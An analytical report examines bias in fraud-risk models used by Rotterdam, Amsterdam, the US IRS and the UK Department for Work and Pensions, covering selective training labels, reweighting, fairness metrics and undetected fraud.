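From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used boosted trees to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped to build, had 315 inputs, ranging from age and sex to caseworkers' notes. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code. It also got the training data, without names or fraud labels, because the city had accidentally left that data in a file of charts.

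The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, and about half of them were labelled "fraud". Among recipients the city had picked at random, only about 21% had broken a rule. Some people were in the training data because of random checks, and others because of tip-offs, campaigns aimed at particular groups or earlier scores from the model.

An inflated share of fraud in the training data does little harm if the extra cases are typical, because the model's builder can correct the probabilities afterwards, as with undersampling. Cases found through tip-offs and campaigns are not typical. Suppose 21% of both men and women break the rules. The city finds women mainly through tips, 60% of which are correct, and men mainly through campaigns, where 20% of those investigated have broken a rule. A model trained on these cases will rate women as three times as likely to commit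 fraud. Lighthouse Reports thinks such distortions are very likely, but could not establish which groups they affected.

People under 27 make up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the city's contained 52. If the city had chosen those 52 at random and half had committed fraud, the estimated fraud rate for the age group would still have a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way. Yet age influenced the risk score nearly three times as much as any other input, and younger people scored higher.

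To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the data, set that characteristic to one value for everyone in the first copy and another value for everyone in the second, and compared how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth.

| Change to everybody's record | Times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 |
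| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 |

These differences are in the model's scores. The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not test whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men or missed more fraud by men. Some of their hypothetical people also had unlikely combinations of traits, such as being 60 with a small child.

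The "fraud" label probably added to the language effect because it included honest mistakes. A recipient with poor Dutch who misread a letter about reporting income got the same label as someone who cheated on purpose. The inputs also included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and attitude. Caseworkers were less likely to record comments on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, which slightly raised those people's scores.

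According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find a violation 21% of the time, checks on people the model flagged would find one about 32% of the time, so about two thirds of the people it sent to investigators would have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the inputs four times, that no such model could be entirely free of bias, and that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city's code included a script to check whether the model picked some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

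### Amsterdam's reweighted model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 inputs, none of them a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic background, to flag new welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse worked on the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished it.

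The training data again came from past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas the old manual process flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city set the threshold at a score of 0.56. If 7% were the true share and the training cases were otherwise typical, the correction formula for undersampling would convert that score to a probability of about 9%, so the threshold was probably very loose even though it looked strict.

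Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published error rates for this first version of the model. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
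| Wrongly flagged, share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| Wrong flags, share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| Missed, share of those who needed investigating | 56% | 41% | 0.7 |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But that row divides by everyone in the group, including people the city had reason to investigate. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the gap was wider, at 1.7 times. Among Dutch applicants, the model also missed more of the cases that needed investigating. Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments for the artificial group with more fraud.

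The gap was widest for applicants of non-Western nationality, whom the model wrongly flagged almost twice as often as Western applicants. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

#### The reweighting and the pilot

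The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest it did the opposite. On the earlier applications, the share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal in the two groups, as intended. But the gap between the groups in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to help, were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and that gap widened too.

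From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city had said in its public register of algorithms that it would use the pilot to decide whether this way of working was better for residents. It shelved the model in late November.

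Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold would have cut the excess investigations, but this does not explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting may be one reason. Suppose the city had applied the standard weights from the previous section to Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, using the rates of investigation-worthy cases implied by the table (47% and 60%). If the model could tell the groups apart, the weights would raise a Dutch applicant's odds by about 13% and cut a non-Dutch applicant's by a third. The 0.56 threshold would then flag Dutch applicants with at least a 53% chance of being investigation-worthy, but non-Dutch applicants only if their chance was above 66%.

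Such a correction is fixed when the model is trained. If the groups differed less among the 2023 applicants than among the people the city had previously investigated, the weights would overcorrect in the direction the pilot showed. The model also had no nationality column, so the weights could affect it only through other inputs, some of which were probably related to sex or parenthood. That would explain why the correction also affected groups it did not target.

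This explanation fits the results, but the audit does not prove it. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may account for part of the reversal, and the investigators' standards may have changed. The city had no comparison group because the model entirely replaced the old process during the pilot. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. European privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and sent them totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

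Reweighting can pass a test on past cases and fail on new ones, as it did in Amsterdam. A bank that reweights should recheck every group on live cases, not only the group it meant to help, and keep handling some cases with the old process for comparison.

### What the US tax authority set out to find

A model trained on representative data can still treat groups unequally if it predicts the wrong thing. The clearest case comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which neither records taxpayers' race nor uses it to select audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), a team that included IRS and Treasury staff, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

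"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimated each taxpayer's race from first name, surname and neighbourhood, and calculated a range for the true gap in audit rates. The study checked the assumptions behind that range by matching some taxpayers to records of self-reported race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, or roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers against about 0.4% of the rest.

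Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds* reports that this explains only a small part of the gap. More than three quarters came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants, which it did even when the researchers compared people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

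#### Two targets, two results

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated their own selection models on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoids the problem of selective labels. They varied what the model was meant to find:

- **Overclaimed credits.** The IRS says publicly that its main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for people who claim too much in refundable credits. With this target, the simulated model audited Black claimants at higher rates than others.
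- **All unpaid tax.** When the target was the total amount of tax underreported, from any source, the model audited Black claimants at lower rates than others.

Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides so much business income that he appears poor, which saves him $6,000 in tax and brings him $2,000 in credits he should not have. A model that looks for overclaimed credits ranks the first claimant higher, although the second owes $8,000 in total. In the real data, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants who owed most were typically like the second claimant, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children.

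If the IRS used the new target to audit the same number of EITC claimants, it would examine business income more often and children's eligibility less often. Each audit would cost more, but together they would uncover more unpaid tax. The choice of target therefore depends partly on budget, because auditing a child's eligibility by letter is cheap.

The model's target does not fully explain the racial gap in audits, which was larger than the differences in overclaiming would predict. The researchers found signs that the available data, such as indicators of who has custody of a child, predicted errors less well for some racial groups, and that a different model could narrow the gap without finding much less overclaiming. Human prejudice in choosing whom to audit is an unlikely cause, because selection is largely automated and the staff do not know anyone's race.

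False alarms are also expensive for these taxpayers. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and it generally disallows the claim if it gets no reply to its letter. An audit may therefore record an error only because the taxpayer could not find the documents or did not understand the letter. A model trained on ordinary audits could learn that pattern too.

Treasury officials knew about the findings, according to the Star Tribune, and the department had set up an advisory committee on disparities that affect Americans of colour.

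### Britain's benefit advances and the people who check the flags

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audited its own model for screening advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance on their first payment. The model scores each request and refers high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups on requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It counted a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance.

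| Group | Compared with | Times as likely to be referred | Times as likely that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

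Claimants over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP regards a result as good if the two ratios point the same way, so that a group referred more often also has a larger share of correct referrals. It was therefore satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. But this rule is too lenient. If 30% of single claimants' referrals were correct, only about 7% of couples' would be, and the model would wrongly refer couples about 10% more often than single people, although it refers them less often overall. For claimants aged 55 to 65, DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". It wrongly referred them at least 2.8 times as often as claimants aged 35 to 44.

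Reviewers refused about the same share of UK and non-UK nationals' requests that the model referred, which suggests that its referrals were equally well founded for both groups. But the reviewers' decisions are the only evidence of fraud, so a wrongly refused request counts as a correct referral. If reviewers refused foreign nationals more readily on the same evidence, the two rates could match even though the model flagged too many foreign nationals.

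Those decisions may also shape later versions of the model. Its training target is the outcomes of past advance requests, according to DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which has the same title as the fairness assessment. DWP withheld its description of how representative the training data are, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the age gap comes from the data.

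DWP appears to have done more than the Dutch cities to keep its model from influencing reviewers. Its reviewers do not see the risk score or know that the model referred a case, and the department mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests. A reviewer who saw a high score might look harder for a reason to refuse, and the refusal would then seem to confirm the score. Hiding the score prevents this but does not remove reviewers' own biases.

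#### The reply and the 2026 updates

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, because a person makes every decision and approved requests took a median of only one day longer. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had also found significant disparities by disability and marital status.

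In a letter to Parliament, the department's top official said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He said the department's controls as a whole had prevented far larger losses. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether such savings justified the tool (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP answered that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that safeguards protected genuine claimants, but it did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost.

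The department has since taken part in two further checks. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. In August, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified information from DWP satisfied the authority that nationality was not an input. But the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often, possibly because other inputs stand in for nationality.

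In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and the rates for each protected group. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The answer evidently does not count referrals to employees who review advances. By November, DWP was testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

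### Fraud among people nobody checked

None of the three welfare audits could measure how much fraud each group's unflagged members committed. Rotterdam's random checks allow a rough estimate for all recipients together. If 21% of the 30,000 recipients had broken a rule, that would be about 6,300 people, and 1,000 investigations with a 32% success rate would have found about 320 of them, or 5%. The journalists could not break this estimate down by age or sex because the city did not tell them which people in the training data it had chosen at random.

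In Lighthouse Reports' account of Amsterdam's model, an unflagged application counts as correctly cleared if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate it. A fraudulent application that both the model and the caseworkers missed would therefore count as correctly cleared. The miss rates of 56% and 41% in the table are probably too low as a result, and the gap between the groups could be too large or too small.

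Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has the data to estimate how much fraud its model misses but has not published an estimate. It reviews a random sample of low-risk requests partly to monitor missed fraud, yet its assessment reports only that high-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a combined sample of high- and low-risk requests. If half of that sample had been high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2, so the department presumably drew the same fraction from each category, which makes the sample resemble all requests. If so, the share of fraud the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. A model that referred 5% of requests would catch about 15% of the fraud that reviewers can recognise and miss the other 85%. DWP withholds the share its model refers, so outsiders cannot calculate the real figure.

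DWP cannot compare missed fraud by ethnicity, disability or sex because too few claimants answer its voluntary equality questions. Among claimants with high-risk requests, the response rate was below the 70% minimum that DWP requires for analysis. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

Only the American study had enough random audits to estimate what the usual selection misses. These audits check a return almost line by line, which takes so much work that the IRS uses them for only about 2% of the returns it audits. Random audits also put honest people through an investigation. At Rotterdam's violation rate of 21%, a city would have to investigate about 480 randomly chosen members of a group to find 100 violations, and about 380 of them would have done nothing wrong. Random checks are easier to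 justify when they delay a payment by a day than when they involve a home visit.
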